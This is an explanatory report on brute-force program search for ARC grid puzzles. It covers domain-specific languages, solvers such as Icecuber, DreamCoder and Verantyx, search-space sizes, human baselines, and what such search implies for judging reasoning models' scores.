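# Brute-Force Program Search on ARC Puzzles, and What It Implies for Reasoning Models

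## The puzzles and the claim about brute force

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published it in 2019 to test whether a person or a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. People can solve most of the puzzles without practice. Software, including large language models, did badly on them for years.

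The first method to make real progress was brute-force program search. A programmer writes a small language designed for the puzzles, called a domain-specific language (DSL). Its built-in operations, called primitives, are steps such as "mirror the grid" or "keep the largest object". A computer then strings these primitives together in every combination up to some length, runs each combination on the examples, and keeps any that turn every example input into its output. The search needs no training, and it doesn't estimate which combinations are most likely to work.

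This old-fashioned method became relevant again with reasoning models, which are language models trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and o3, both from late 2024, are early examples. Chollet has described them as searching through programs too. If he is right, a high ARC score could come from a lot of trial and error, and it would be weaker evidence of reasoning than it appears.

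### What an ARC task looks like

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) includes a task in which each input grid contains a red object and a blue object, some distance apart. The output grid is the same except that the red object has moved towards the blue one until they touch. The test-taker is not told this rule, but sees a few example pairs and then has to draw the output for a new input grid.

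Suppose the blue object lies four squares below the red one in the first pair. "Move the red object down four squares" fits that pair, and so does "drop the red object until it hits something". A second pair with the blue object to the left rules out both, but "move towards the blue object until they touch" still fits. If the blue object lay below the red one in every pair, the examples alone could not show which rule was correct.

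Other tasks involve completing a symmetrical pattern, removing noise, picking out the object that occurs most often, or extending a diagonal line that bounces off an obstacle. Grids can be any size up to 30 by 30 cells, though the median is only about 9 by 10, and each cell is one of ten colours. Most tasks have two to six example pairs, typically three. The test-taker must choose the output grid's size and fill in every cell, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

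That last condition makes guessing at answers hopeless. A full-sized grid has 900 cells with ten possible colours each, so *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) gives a figure of 10<sup>900</sup> possible answers per task, exactly one of which earns credit. Nobody can check a guessed grid, because the correct output is hidden, but anyone can run a guessed program on the example pairs and see whether it reproduces the outputs.

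Chollet also limited what a test-taker needs to know. The tasks draw on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge. This consists of knowing that objects hold together and persist, knowing that some things move as if they had goals, counting and comparing small numbers, and understanding elementary geometry such as symmetry or being inside something. The tasks contain no language and no quantities much above ten. Having so few concepts to cover should make a DSL easier to write. But each task combines them under its own rule, so stored solutions to old tasks should help little with new ones.

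### The sets and the number of guesses

The original collection had 1,000 tasks: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that Chollet kept private. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) lists the same two public sets, with the easier tasks in the training set, but describes a private set of 100 tasks and a "semi-private" set of another 100. The private tasks are for contests in which entries run without internet access. The semi-private tasks are for commercial models that testers can only reach over the internet, so the companies running those models have in principle had a chance to see the tasks.

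Scores on different ARC task sets are not directly comparable. Anyone can download the public tasks and their answers, so they may appear in a model's training data. The private tasks are hidden, but four contests used the same 100 of them, and the organisers reported around 10,000 scores to entrants. Each score revealed a tiny amount of information about the hidden answers. Chollet and colleagues also suspect, on what they call anecdotal evidence, that the sets differ in how hard people find them.

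Chollet's 2019 rules allowed three guesses per test grid, to cover slight ambiguities and accidental mistakes, but the ARC Prize contests, which began in 2024, allow two. The original collection is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from ARC-AGI-2 (2025), a harder set in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 (2026), which consists of interactive games.

### What Chollet said

Chollet said on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* that, given the right DSL, "extremely crude, basic, brute force program iteration can solve ARC at human level". Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025) quote the passage in *HEY PENTTI, WE DID (MORE OF) IT!*, a paper about encoding programs in neural networks. The interview dates from around the NeurIPS machine-learning conference of December 2024 and came out on 9 January 2025, according to the episode's page in the podcast directory Metacast (*Francois Chollet*,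 2025).

The line about the DSL follows a passage about o1, in which Chollet said that nobody can assign o1 a fixed ARC score without also fixing the amount of compute, because more compute always improves the result. The improvement is logarithmic, so each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points. He added that this was already true of brute-force program search before o1. The line about the DSL then illustrates how far compute alone could in principle take a very simple method. In a second passage, he made the same comparison for the "test-time scaling law", the observation that a model's accuracy rises with the compute it spends on answering, and said that it was not really new.

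The passage compares two curves but does not state that o1 enumerates programs. Hanley and colleagues read it as saying that the search in OpenAI's o-series is akin to brute force over a well-constrained space, which goes further than the words they quote. Chollet did hold a similar view, and had described o3 as a program search carried out in natural language. But in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, ARC Prize's announcement of o3's scores of 75.7% and 87.5%, he also said that these numbers were not just the result of brute-force compute. He knew of o3's result when he gave the interview but was not free to mention it.

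The claim is also conditional on having the right DSL, which nobody had yet written. When Chollet spoke, the best single brute-force entry had reached 40% on the private set. His claim was therefore a prediction, and it depends heavily on what "right" means. If a DSL had a thousand primitives, each of which solved one particular ARC task, even the crudest search would solve those tasks at once, but it would fail on the first new one. The claim is interesting only if somebody could write the right DSL before seeing the hidden tasks.

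Chollet himself sketched an ARC solver in 2019 that began with a DSL able to express a solution to any ARC task. He said that creating this DSL would be hard because nobody can formally define what counts as a possible ARC task, and he called this subproblem critical to progress in general AI. The condition "assuming you have the right DSL" therefore assumes that this subproblem is already solved.

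### The argument step by step

The line of thought that leads from brute force to doubts about reasoning models goes like this:

1. Every ARC task has a short solution program in some DSL.
2. The example pairs provide a cheap check on any candidate program.
3. So a computer that keeps listing and checking candidates will, with enough compute, find the solution program.
4. The o-series models also gain from extra compute, along a similar curve.
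5. So their ARC scores may be a sign of search, and not of abstraction, meaning the discovery of the general rule in terms that carry over to new cases.

Chollet did not lay out the argument in these steps. The step about listing and checking expands on his sentence about the DSL, the step about compute is his comparison with o1, and the conclusion is one that someone who shares his view of intelligence would draw. Each step could be wrong even if the others are right, and this report examines each one below.

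A program can reproduce all the examples and still be wrong about the test grid, as with the red object that always happened to move down. Chollet wrote in 2019 that the simplest program to pass the examples would often not be the one that generalises. With enough compute, a search is guaranteed to find a program that fits the examples if the DSL contains one, but that program may not solve the puzzle.

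The comparison of curves is also open to challenge. In its comments on o1, ARC Prize said that search produces logarithmic gains only if it has an external verifier that contains the answer. In brute-force program search, the example pairs serve at least partly as that verifier. It is much less clear what fills that role when a language model reasons in prose and then writes down a grid. Two methods can also improve at the same rate for different reasons. A similar curve is a reason to suspect search in the o-series, but I would not conclude more than that without evidence from the chains of thought.

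### What counts as human level

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) report the best measurement of human performance on ARC-AGI-1 in *H-ARC*. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them $10 each. Most participants got five randomly chosen tasks, with three guesses per task and no time limit. After each guess they learned only whether it was right. Ten to twelve people attempted each of the 800 public tasks.

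| Public set | One guess | Two guesses | Three guesses | Tasks that at least one person solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (400 tasks) | 59.9% | 72.6% | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| Evaluation (400 tasks) | 47.8% | 60.2% | 64.2% | 98.8% |

These averages are less certain than they look. About a quarter of the participants on the evaluation tasks dropped out before finishing. The three-guess average falls to 55.9% if every task they skipped counts as a failure, and rises to 68.9% if every one counts as a success. The researchers also graded only the first test grid of each task, which made the few tasks with more than one slightly easier. Nearly a tenth of the wrong answers were copies of a grid already on the screen, so some failures may reflect a lack of effort more than a lack of ability. LeGris and colleagues describe the average as what a paid internet worker will typically do at that rate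 of pay.

Other groups of people did much better. In an earlier experiment, people averaged 83.8% on 40 of the training tasks. Two people who tested the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. No comparable crowd measurement exists for the private set. *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, 2026) examines how people arrive at their rules, including how they generalise wrongly.

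The 2024 ARC Prize contest offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85% on the private set. That target is well above the average online worker's score and well below the two testers' scores. "Human level" could mean anything from about 60% to 98%, and Chollet's passage about brute force doesn't specify a group of people or a set of tasks. Together, the entries to the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved 49% of the private set, nearly all by brute force. Because that score pools many entries, it should be compared with the pooled score of many people, which is 98.8%, though on the public tasks. By that comparison, brute force had covered about half the distance to human level. The 49% looks close to human level only when compared with the average worker's 60%, which allows two guesses.

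### Skill and intelligence

Chollet would not consider a brute-force program intelligent even if it matched the best human testers. This follows from his 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. That efficiency depends on how much skill the system gains over a range of tasks, given the knowledge it started with, the practice it has had, and how far the new tasks differ from that practice. Skill is only the product of intelligence, and a developer who knows the task in advance can make a system reach any level of skill by building in knowledge or adding training data.

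Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores good responses to a huge number of situations and handles a new situation by returning the response for the nearest stored one. With enough entries, it could play any given video game well, but it would be useless at a different one. Knoop and Chollet (2024), in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*, compare skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect places the network doesn't yet reach.

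Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it was not thinking. Chollet's answer to this old complaint is that chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person because nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that are useful for much else. A chess program can play well using methods that are useful only for chess.

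Brute force was not supposed to work on ARC, because every hidden task is new. When it worked on many tasks, Chollet and colleagues concluded that a large fraction of ARC-AGI-1 was too susceptible to brute force to be of much use in measuring progress towards general intelligence. Chollet had warned in the original paper that ARC might be vulnerable to unintelligent shortcuts, and had planned public contests partly to find them. That counts against the objection a sceptic could raise, that the conclusion changed the standard after the fact.

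The harder problem is that a brute-force searcher, unlike a lookup table, can solve tasks it has not seen before. It finds a working program from about three examples. In Chollet's own formal framework, an engine that does this for ARC tasks is an "intelligent system", and the program it produces is the skill. The searcher has had no more practice on the task than a person has, so any argument for rating it lower has to rest on something other than practice.

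One candidate is compute. Knoop and Chollet point out that a person working on an ARC task sees a couple of possible solutions and checks them, rather than generating and testing millions of programs. The results of LeGris and colleagues are consistent with this. People who solved a task most often did so on the first guess, and participants spent under seven minutes per guess on average, even on the harder set. But the 2019 definition leaves compute out of its central measure; Chollet mentions it there as a further kind of efficiency one may consider.

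The other candidate is the DSL, which contains whatever its author learned from studying hundreds of public tasks. The definition counts this prior knowledge against the system, but it is hard to say by how much, since Chollet conceded that measuring a system's prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He recommended comparing only systems that start from similar knowledge, and the knowledge in a DSL written by someone who has spent months on ARC puzzles may be very different from what a person knows when attempting their first puzzle.

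## The language the programs are written in

A DSL for grid puzzles consists of types, primitives and rules for combining them. The types are the kinds of thing a program can handle, such as grids, objects, colours and whole numbers. Each primitive takes inputs of particular types and returns a result of a particular type. Any combination in which the types match is legal, and a complete program must take a grid and return a grid.

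PeARL, which Mikel Bober-Irizar and Soumya Banerjee designed for *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, has 77 primitives. Its primitive `topCol` takes a grid and returns the most common colour in it, while `filterCol` takes a grid and a colour and erases every other colour. The program `filterCol(input, topCol(input))` combines them to keep only the most common colour. A search can skip any program that passes `filterCol` a number where it needs a colour, which saves a great deal of work because mismatched combinations usually far outnumber legal ones. Some primitives also accept other operations as inputs. For example, `mapSplit8` splits a grid into objects and applies a chosen operation to each.

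### A task solved in four steps

In one of the public training tasks, the output is twice as wide and twice as tall as the input. The original pattern sits in the top left quarter and its mirror images fill the other three, as in a kaleidoscope. Butt, Manczak and colleagues (2024), in *CodeIt*, describe the primitives of arc-dsl, a language that Michael Hodel published in 2023. Four of them are enough for this task:

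```
a      = vmirror(input)       flip the grid left to right
b      = hconcat(input, a)    put the flipped copy on the right
c      = hmirror(b)           flip the widened grid top to bottom
output = vconcat(b, c)        put that copy underneath
```

If the top row of the input is red then blue, the top row of `b` is red, blue, blue, red. The program doesn't specify any colours or grid sizes, so it also works on the test grid.

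The length of the solution depends on the language. With a primitive for making kaleidoscopes, the program would be one step long. With primitives that could only copy single cells, it would need loops and coordinates. If every primitive only changed colours, no program could solve the task.

### Coverage and economy

A language's coverage is the share of tasks that have a correct program in it. Extra compute can't raise a score above the coverage. GridCoder, a solver that uses a neural network to guide its search, has a DSL that can express solutions to only 29 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, so it can't score more than about 7% on them.

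Economy is how short the correct programs are, and it determines how much computation the search needs. With *n* primitives there are *n<sup>d</sup>* chains of *d* steps, and a blind search may have to try most of them. The last column below uses 18 steps because that is a typical length for the arc-dsl programs discussed later.

| Primitives | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
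| 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1.0 million | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| 60 | 3,600 | 216,000 | 13 million | 10<sup>32</sup> |
| 160 | 25,600 | 4.1 million | 655 million | 5 × 10<sup>39</sup> |

These counts are rough because type rules remove many chains, but primitives that need a colour, a direction or an earlier result as an extra input add many more. Given an hour of processor time per task, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's solver generated an average of about 3.9 million programs, roughly the number of three-step chains that 160 primitives allow.

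Every ARC task has a solution in Python, but most valid Python programs do nothing useful to a grid, and no existing computer could list enough of them to reach the right one by chance. A domain-specific language (DSL) gives up the ability to solve some tasks so that a larger share of its programs are worth testing.

Enlarging a DSL raises its coverage and usually also the number of programs to search. For example, Verantyx, a solver by a student in Japan who goes by kofdai, went from solving 113 of the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2 in version 19 to 161 in version 36. The early updates added as many as 14 tasks each, and the later ones between one and five. At that point, one of its components tried all two-step chains of 32 primitives, which makes 1,024 programs. kofdai later said the vocabulary had about 60 primitives. With 60 primitives instead of 32, there are about three and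 a half times as many two-step chains and twelve times as many four-step chains.

A new primitive can also shorten the search if it combines several old ones. Suppose a task needs four steps in a language of 60 primitives, which gives about 13 million chains to search. If the designer adds a primitive that does two of those steps at once, the task needs three steps with 61 primitives, or about 227,000 chains. For every task that still needs four steps, the number of chains grows by about 7%. The addition reduces the total search if enough tasks share the steps it replaces, but the designer can only judge that from the tasks they have seen.

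### Languages that people have written

In 2019, Chollet sketched a solver whose domain-specific language (DSL) would be able to express a solution to every possible ARC task, and whose search would reuse parts of programs that had worked on earlier tasks. But the set of possible ARC tasks has no formal definition, so a designer can't prove that a language covers every task and can only test it on existing ones.

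Hodel's arc-dsl has 160 primitives, according to Agemo's *Summer of ARC-AGI Part 1*. He used it to write a solution for each of the 400 public training tasks, the longest of which is 58 lines. He wanted a language that could express solutions to arbitrary ARC tasks with only a few, generic primitives, according to the documentation of a later version on Ecosyste.ms' *arc-dsl-llm*. Santilli, in *arc-dsl*, notes that the package doesn't appear to contain any program search. The language covers every training task because Hodel could see the tasks and solved them himself.

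Programs in arc-dsl are much longer. *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (Hodel, 2024) describes another set of arc-dsl programs, which Hodel wrote to check artificially generated variants of the training tasks. The median program makes 18 calls to primitives. These programs have to handle more varied grids than the original examples, so shorter ones would often be enough for the originals. Still, a computer that had tested a billion 18-step chains per second since the Big Bang would have covered less than a trillionth of the possible chains.

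As a baseline, Butt and colleagues generated arc-dsl programs by picking primitives and their inputs at random. This solved 6 of the 400 public evaluation tasks. Their own system, CodeIt, in which a language model learns to write arc-dsl programs, solved 59. Even with this guidance, program length mattered a lot. On training tasks held out for validation, CodeIt solved almost every task whose hand-written solution had ten lines or fewer, and none whose solution had more than eleven.

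Nobody knows how many of the 400 evaluation tasks can be solved in arc-dsl. At least 65 (16%) can, because CodeIt and a simpler method that randomly changed Hodel's solutions together found correct programs for that many. Butt and colleagues acknowledge that some of the others may have no solution in the language.

*Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2025) uses a much smaller language, with 11 operations that act on objects described only by their colour, centre and shape. A program is a set of if-then rules. A rule might recolour every single-pixel object that isn't grey. The operation `GRAVITY` slides an object in a given direction until it touches another object or the edge of the grid, which is most of what the task with the red and blue objects requires.

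The language is built around objects because people seem to reason that way. Recordings of people working on ARC tasks show them moving and editing groups of pixels together. But a group of touching pixels may be one object in one puzzle and three in another, so the solver has to work out how to divide the grid while looking for the rule.

Joffe and Eliasmith's solver scored 10.8% on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 3.0% on the public evaluation tasks, partly because its language has limited coverage. An object can have only one colour, for instance, and no rule can refer directly to its symmetry or its number of pixels. But Joffe and Eliasmith also criticise larger languages, saying that DSLs able to solve all existing ARC tasks are "massive" and may still fail on new ones.

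A third design, presented by Ferré (2023) in *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models*, searches for a joint description of the input and output grids in terms of their objects, rather than a series of step-by-step transformations. It prefers the description that allows the shortest encoding of the examples. Butt and colleagues report that this method solved 96 of the public training tasks and 23 of the public evaluation tasks.

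### Who does the abstraction?

A designer who has seen the tasks can make the program that solves almost any of them short. Suppose the designer notices that a dozen tasks involve completing a symmetrical pattern, and adds a primitive that does this. The search will then solve those tasks with programs of a step or two, but the designer, not the search, found the general rule. Weights & Biases' *Thoughts on the ARC benchmark*, a commentary on the 2020 contest, dismisses the results on these grounds as "just a lot of engineering to incorporate priors and do fast program search".

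Chollet's 2019 paper has a formal way to express this. If *S* is the shortest program that solves a task, a system's prior knowledge of the task is

prior knowledge = 1 − *H*(*S* | system) / *H*(*S*)

where *H*(*S*) is the length of the shortest description of *S*, and *H*(*S* | system) is the length of the description that is still necessary for someone who already has the system, including its DSL. Picking one primitive out of 160 takes about seven bits of information. If a single primitive solves the task, the search has only those seven bits left to discover, and for a complicated rule the value is close to 1. If the solution takes 18 primitives, the search has to discover about 130 bits, plus the inputs to each step. Nobody can compute *H* exactly, so the formula can't give an actual DSL a score, but it does show why a short program is poor evidence that the search did much of the work.

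kofdai, who wrote Verantyx, more or less concedes the point. When a Hacker News commenter asked what the human contribution was, kofdai answered in *I beat Grok 4 on ARC-AGI-2 using a CPU-only symbolic engine* that it was the design of the DSL. kofdai's method was to study the tasks the solver had failed, find a geometric pattern in them and design a new primitive for it, which typically solved one to three more tasks. kofdai expected each of the roughly 778 remaining tasks to need a new primitive too. This looks a lot like a person solving puzzles one at a time and storing the answers as primitives.

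Verantyx's scores also come from the same 1,000 tasks that kofdai studied. ARC Prize lists these as training data, though kofdai called them the public evaluation set. The actual public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2 has only 120 tasks, which are much harder, and ARC Prize asks developers not to look at them while building a solver. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that three months of work produced correct programs for only 8 of the 120. A score on the training tasks is therefore weak evidence of how the same primitives would do on new tasks.

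Defenders of hand-written languages can reply that people start with concepts too. ARC assumes that people already know what an object or a mirror image is, and nobody thinks less of their solutions because of it. A DSL that contained only core knowledge would give a program the same start.

Existing DSLs probably don't meet this description. Ferré notes that some of the tasks people find hardest, those involving logic and symmetry, are among the easiest for solvers with a DSL. This suggests that a DSL's primitives make different tasks easy than the concepts people start with do. People also adapt their concepts to the puzzle. In the studies that Joffe and Eliasmith review, participants described shapes as "flowers" or as having "tails". A person can invent such a description on first seeing a task, but a fixed DSL has to express it with primitives chosen beforehand.

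One fixed language has to work on private tasks that its designer hasn't seen, so the score on those tasks shows how far the designer's concepts carry over. The best evidence comes from Johan Sokrates Wind, who won the 2020 contest as Icecuber. He reported that a domain-specific language based on the training tasks did poorly, so he solved 100 of the public evaluation tasks by hand and based his primitives on those. When Bober-Irizar and Banerjee ran his program, it solved 160 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 40%. *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper that introduced a harder set of ARC tasks, reports that the best entry of 2020 scored 20% on the private tasks.

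If Wind's solver got all of the 100 tasks he had studied and 20% of the other 300, it would have solved 160 tasks, or 40% of the 400. Nobody has published that breakdown, and the private tasks may be harder, or the contest's time limits may have held the solver back. But the figures are consistent with the suspicion that much of the 40% came from Wind's own work on the 100 tasks he studied.

The 20% is different, because Wind had never seen the private tasks and could not have written a primitive for any of them. His program solved a fifth of them by combining general operations in ways he had not specified. The objection applies to scores on tasks that the designer has studied, but not to scores on hidden tasks. For Chollet's claim to hold, a language would need programs that solve hidden tasks as well as people do and are short enough for brute force to find. Even arc-dsl, which covers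 all the training tasks, is far from meeting the length requirement.

### Letting the language grow

To avoid relying on the designer for abstraction, a system can invent its own primitives, which is called library learning. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this in repeated cycles. It first solves whatever tasks it can with a small starting language. It then compares the solutions, including rewritten versions of them, and looks for fragments that occur in several. The fragments that would shorten the solutions most become new primitives for the next cycle. In exercises on lists of numbers, DreamCoder began with very basic operations, built a primitive for finding the largest number, and eventually built one for sorting.

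Library learning makes the trade described above automatically. It turns a fragment of several steps into a single primitive, which makes the programs that use it much shorter and the list of primitives slightly longer. DreamCoder also trains a neural network to guess which primitives a task needs.

Simon Alford and colleagues first tried DreamCoder on ARC in 2021. They gave it five primitives and 36 training tasks about symmetry and simple geometry. It solved 22 of the tasks and created some new primitives. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee then gave it the 77 primitives of PeARL and all 800 public tasks. It solved 70 of the 400 training tasks and 18 of the 400 evaluation tasks.

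Those two scores provide almost no evidence about library learning, because the run consisted of a single cycle and new primitives only become available in the next one. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee tested library learning separately on the training tasks, with several cycles and two minutes of processor time per task. The learned primitives added only a few solved tasks, while the neural network almost doubled the number solved. In later cycles the number sometimes fell, because DreamCoder had begun to use compound primitives where simpler ones would have worked. Its programs became more complicated, and more of them fitted the examples but failed on the test grid.

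Bober-Irizar and Banerjee suggest that PeARL was too rich for library learning to add much. They had drawn its primitives from a study of ARC tasks and from Wind's DSL, the best existing one, so it already contained many of the abstractions that library learning could have found. Simpler primitives would leave more to learn, but they would also make the first solutions longer and harder to find, and DreamCoder can only learn from tasks it has already solved. ARC may also suit library learning poorly because each task has its own rule, so its solutions share fewer fragments than solutions to list exercises do.

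Language models have since taken over part of the designer's job. *Capturing Sparks of Abstraction for the ARC Challenge* (late 2024) was an early step, and includes a version of arc-dsl that is easier for language models to read, with solutions to all 400 training tasks. For Verantyx, kofdai chose each new concept, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote most of the function for it and checked it against all 1,000 tasks. The finished solver ran without a language model, and its score levelled off at 24.4% of those tasks.

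kofdai then had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write a separate Python program for each task that was still unsolved. According to Verantyx's website, this raised the total to 82.6% of the same 1,000 public training tasks. A project summarised on Context7's *ARC-AGI* page is closer to DreamCoder: it starts with an empty library, and a language model writes the programs in Python. Imbue (2026) also uses Python. Its system starts each task with a program that returns the input unchanged and has a language model revise it repeatedly. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, this reached 95% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2.

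Python removes the limit on which transformations a program can express, and it wasn't designed for ARC. The amount of search needed now depends on how readily the model writes a suitable program, and hardly at all on how many programs the language allows. But the model's concepts come from its training data, which may include the public ARC tasks and Hodel's solutions to them. It is therefore even harder to tell how much of the abstraction was done before the search began than it is with a language designed for ARC.

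It is harder to prepare a vocabulary in advance for ARC-AGI-3, because players have to discover each game's rules themselves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra recorded the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in a domain-specific shorthand it had developed itself.

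## Listing, testing and choosing programs

Besides having a language, a solver must test enough of the language's programs in the time available and choose an answer when several programs reproduce the examples. The best-documented brute-force solver is Icecuber, Johan Sokrates Wind's winning entry to the 2020 contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions.

### How Icecuber works

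Icecuber's language has 42 functions. Each takes one grid and returns one grid, for instance by cropping it, recolouring it or filling in the inside of its objects. Some functions come in variants. The one that erases a colour has ten, one per colour, and with all the variants the solver has 142 choices at every step. The supplement to *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* describes how it runs:

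1. Icecuber standardises the task's colours and guesses how large the output grid will be.
2. It bundles all of the task's input grids, including the test input, into a single "piece".
3. It applies each of the 142 functions to the whole piece. Every application produces a new piece, with one new grid for each input grid.
4. It applies the functions to the new pieces in turn, until it has chained up to four. It keeps the pieces in a graph, in which each link is a function that turns one piece into another.
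5. It looks for a piece that matches all the example outputs. Such a piece already contains an answer to the test, because the functions ran on the test input too.
6. If no piece matches, it tries to assemble the outputs from several pieces.
7. It ranks the candidates by a rough measure of complexity and submits the top three as its guesses.

The assembling step, the greedy stacker, compensates for the chains being short. It takes a random subset of the examples and finds the piece that best matches the output cells still unexplained. It lays that piece over those already chosen, treating empty cells as transparent, and repeats. Suppose the output shows the blue frames from the input with their interiors filled in red. One piece may contain only the frames and another only the red interiors, and the stacker can lay one over the other.

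Stacking takes little compute because it is greedy. If an output needs three pieces and the graph holds ten million, there are about 10<sup>21</sup> ways to pick three in order. The stacker instead goes through the ten million pieces three times, making about thirty million comparisons. It can go wrong if the piece that looks best at first doesn't belong to any correct combination. Still, Ferré (2025), in *MADIL*, a paper about a rival solver, suggests that stacking was a key reason for Icecuber's success. Most other solvers that searched a hand-written language scored under 10% on the public evaluation and private sets.

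### The number of chains

With Icecuber's 142 choices per step, the formula from the previous section, *n<sup>d</sup>*, gives the numbers of chains below. The times assume a computer that tests a million chains per second.

| Steps | Chains | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,164 | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 2.9 million | 3 seconds |
| 4 | 407 million | 7 minutes |
| 5 | 58 billion | 16 hours |
| 6 | 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 95 days |
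| 10 | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 106 million years |

A contest entry can test every four-step chain for each task, but not every six-step chain, however well the code is written. A solver that needs longer programs must skip most of the chains.

### Merging programs that do the same thing

Many different chains produce the same grids. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice gives back the original, and recolouring a grid before rotating it usually has the same effect as recolouring it afterwards.

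Rotations and reflections are an extreme case. A square grid has seven of them, which allows 2,401 chains of four steps and 282 million chains of ten. At either length, the chains can produce at most eight different results, because a square grid has only eight possible orientations.

When a chain leads to a piece that is already in the graph, Icecuber links to the existing piece instead of exploring the duplicate. The final graph has as many as ten million pieces, about a fortieth of the number of four-step chains, though limits on time and memory may explain some of the difference.

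Matricon, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2024), in *Eco Search*, call two programs observationally equivalent if they give the same output on every example input. They also explain why a search can discard one of the two. A function gives the same result whichever program produced its input grid, so if a longer program containing the discarded one solves the examples, replacing that part with the kept program still solves them. If the search keeps the shorter of the two, the resulting program is no longer than the original.

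This guarantee covers only the grids that the search compares. If the red object from the first section drops four squares in every example, "move down four squares" and "drop until it hits something" produce the same example outputs. A search that compared only those outputs would merge the two programs and keep one. If the gap in the test grid is six squares, the search may have thrown away the right program. Icecuber avoids this because its pieces include the test input, on which the two programs produce different grids. A person taking the test also sees the test input, so using it isn't cheating.

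Merging helps more as chains get longer, but not enough to make a ten-step search practical. With merging, the solver produces ten million pieces after four steps, as many as it would with 56 choices per step and no merging. If that growth rate held, ten steps would produce about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> pieces, one ten-thousandth of the number of chains. At a million pieces per second, a computer would still need about 10,000 years to produce them.

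In some languages, merging shrinks the search much more. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026) describes a small arithmetic language whose several thousand expressions up to depth three have only a few dozen distinct behaviours. In contrast, *Just-in-Time Learning for Bottom-Up Enumerative Synthesis* (2020) describes a text-editing problem that a search with merging had not solved after 20 minutes.

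Xu, Khalil and Sanner (2022), in *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, measured the effect of merging on ARC tasks. Their solver, ARGA, edits objects instead of whole grids, and always continues from the state that looks most like the target output. They ran it on 160 public tasks about objects, with and without merging. On the tasks it solved, merging reduced the average number of stored states from 26,108 to 7,505. But ARGA solved 57 tasks either way, and the average time hardly changed (173 seconds without merging, 179 with it). Presumably the checks for duplicates took about as long as the work they saved.

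ARGA also compares the example inputs with the outputs to find constraints that rule out operations. For example, if the grey objects never move, it discards every operation that would move a grey object. Without these constraints, it stored an average of 12,114 states on the tasks it solved. A person wrote the kinds of constraint into the solver, and ARGA checked which ones held for each task.

### Functions with two inputs

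Every function in Icecuber takes a single grid, so each extra step multiplies the number of chains by 142. A function that takes two grids, such as one that joins them side by side, can combine any stored piece with any other. With *N* pieces there are *N*<sup>2</sup> ordered pairs to try.

Suppose a search starts with 142 pieces and applies one two-grid function to every pair, which gives 20,164 results. Applying the same function to every pair of those gives 407 million, and a third round gives 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Each round squares the number of pieces, whereas a round in a one-grid language only multiplies it by a fixed factor. Merging removes some of the results, but Bober-Irizar and Banerjee conclude that a brute-force search could not go nearly as deep in a language that could combine grids freely.

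Some tasks need two grids at once. The kaleidoscope program in the previous section, for example, joined a grid to its mirror image. Icecuber leaves most such combinations to the stacker, which has far fewer to consider because it can compare pieces with the example outputs and pick the ones that match.

### When several programs fit

A solver can fail because its language contains no solution, or because the search runs out of time before finding one. It can also find a program that reproduces every example but gets the test wrong. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee call this last failure perhaps the hardest to address, because a more complete search doesn't fix it.

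A bigger search can make accidental fits more common. Suppose a wrong program has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing each example pair by accident, independently of the others. Out of ten million wrong programs, about ten will fit two pairs, but the expected number that fit three is only 0.01. Real examples are not independent, since a person wrote them all to illustrate one rule, and a wrong program that fits two of them is quite likely to fit the third. But the calculation shows how accidental fits increase with the number of candidates and decrease with the number of examples.

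Python is the extreme case, because every task has a Python program that stores the example outputs and looks up the right one for each example input. This program fits the examples perfectly but is useless for the test.

Several experiments show how often a program that fits all the examples fails the test. Xu and colleagues ran Icecuber on their 160 object tasks with no time limit and counted only its top-ranked answer. It fitted all the examples on 79 tasks and got 64 tests right. At least 20 of the 79 fits gave a wrong test grid, more than the difference of 15, because some of the 64 correct answers came from programs that didn't fit every example. On recolouring tasks alone, Icecuber fitted all the examples on 23 tasks but got 28 tests right.

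| Solver | Tasks | Fitted every example | Of those, right on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | 160 object tasks | 79 | at most 59 (75%) |
| ARGA | the same 160 | 63 | at most 57 (90%) |
| DreamCoder with PeARL | 800 public tasks | 98 | 88 (90%) |
| MADIL | 400 public evaluation tasks | 69 | 57 (83%) |

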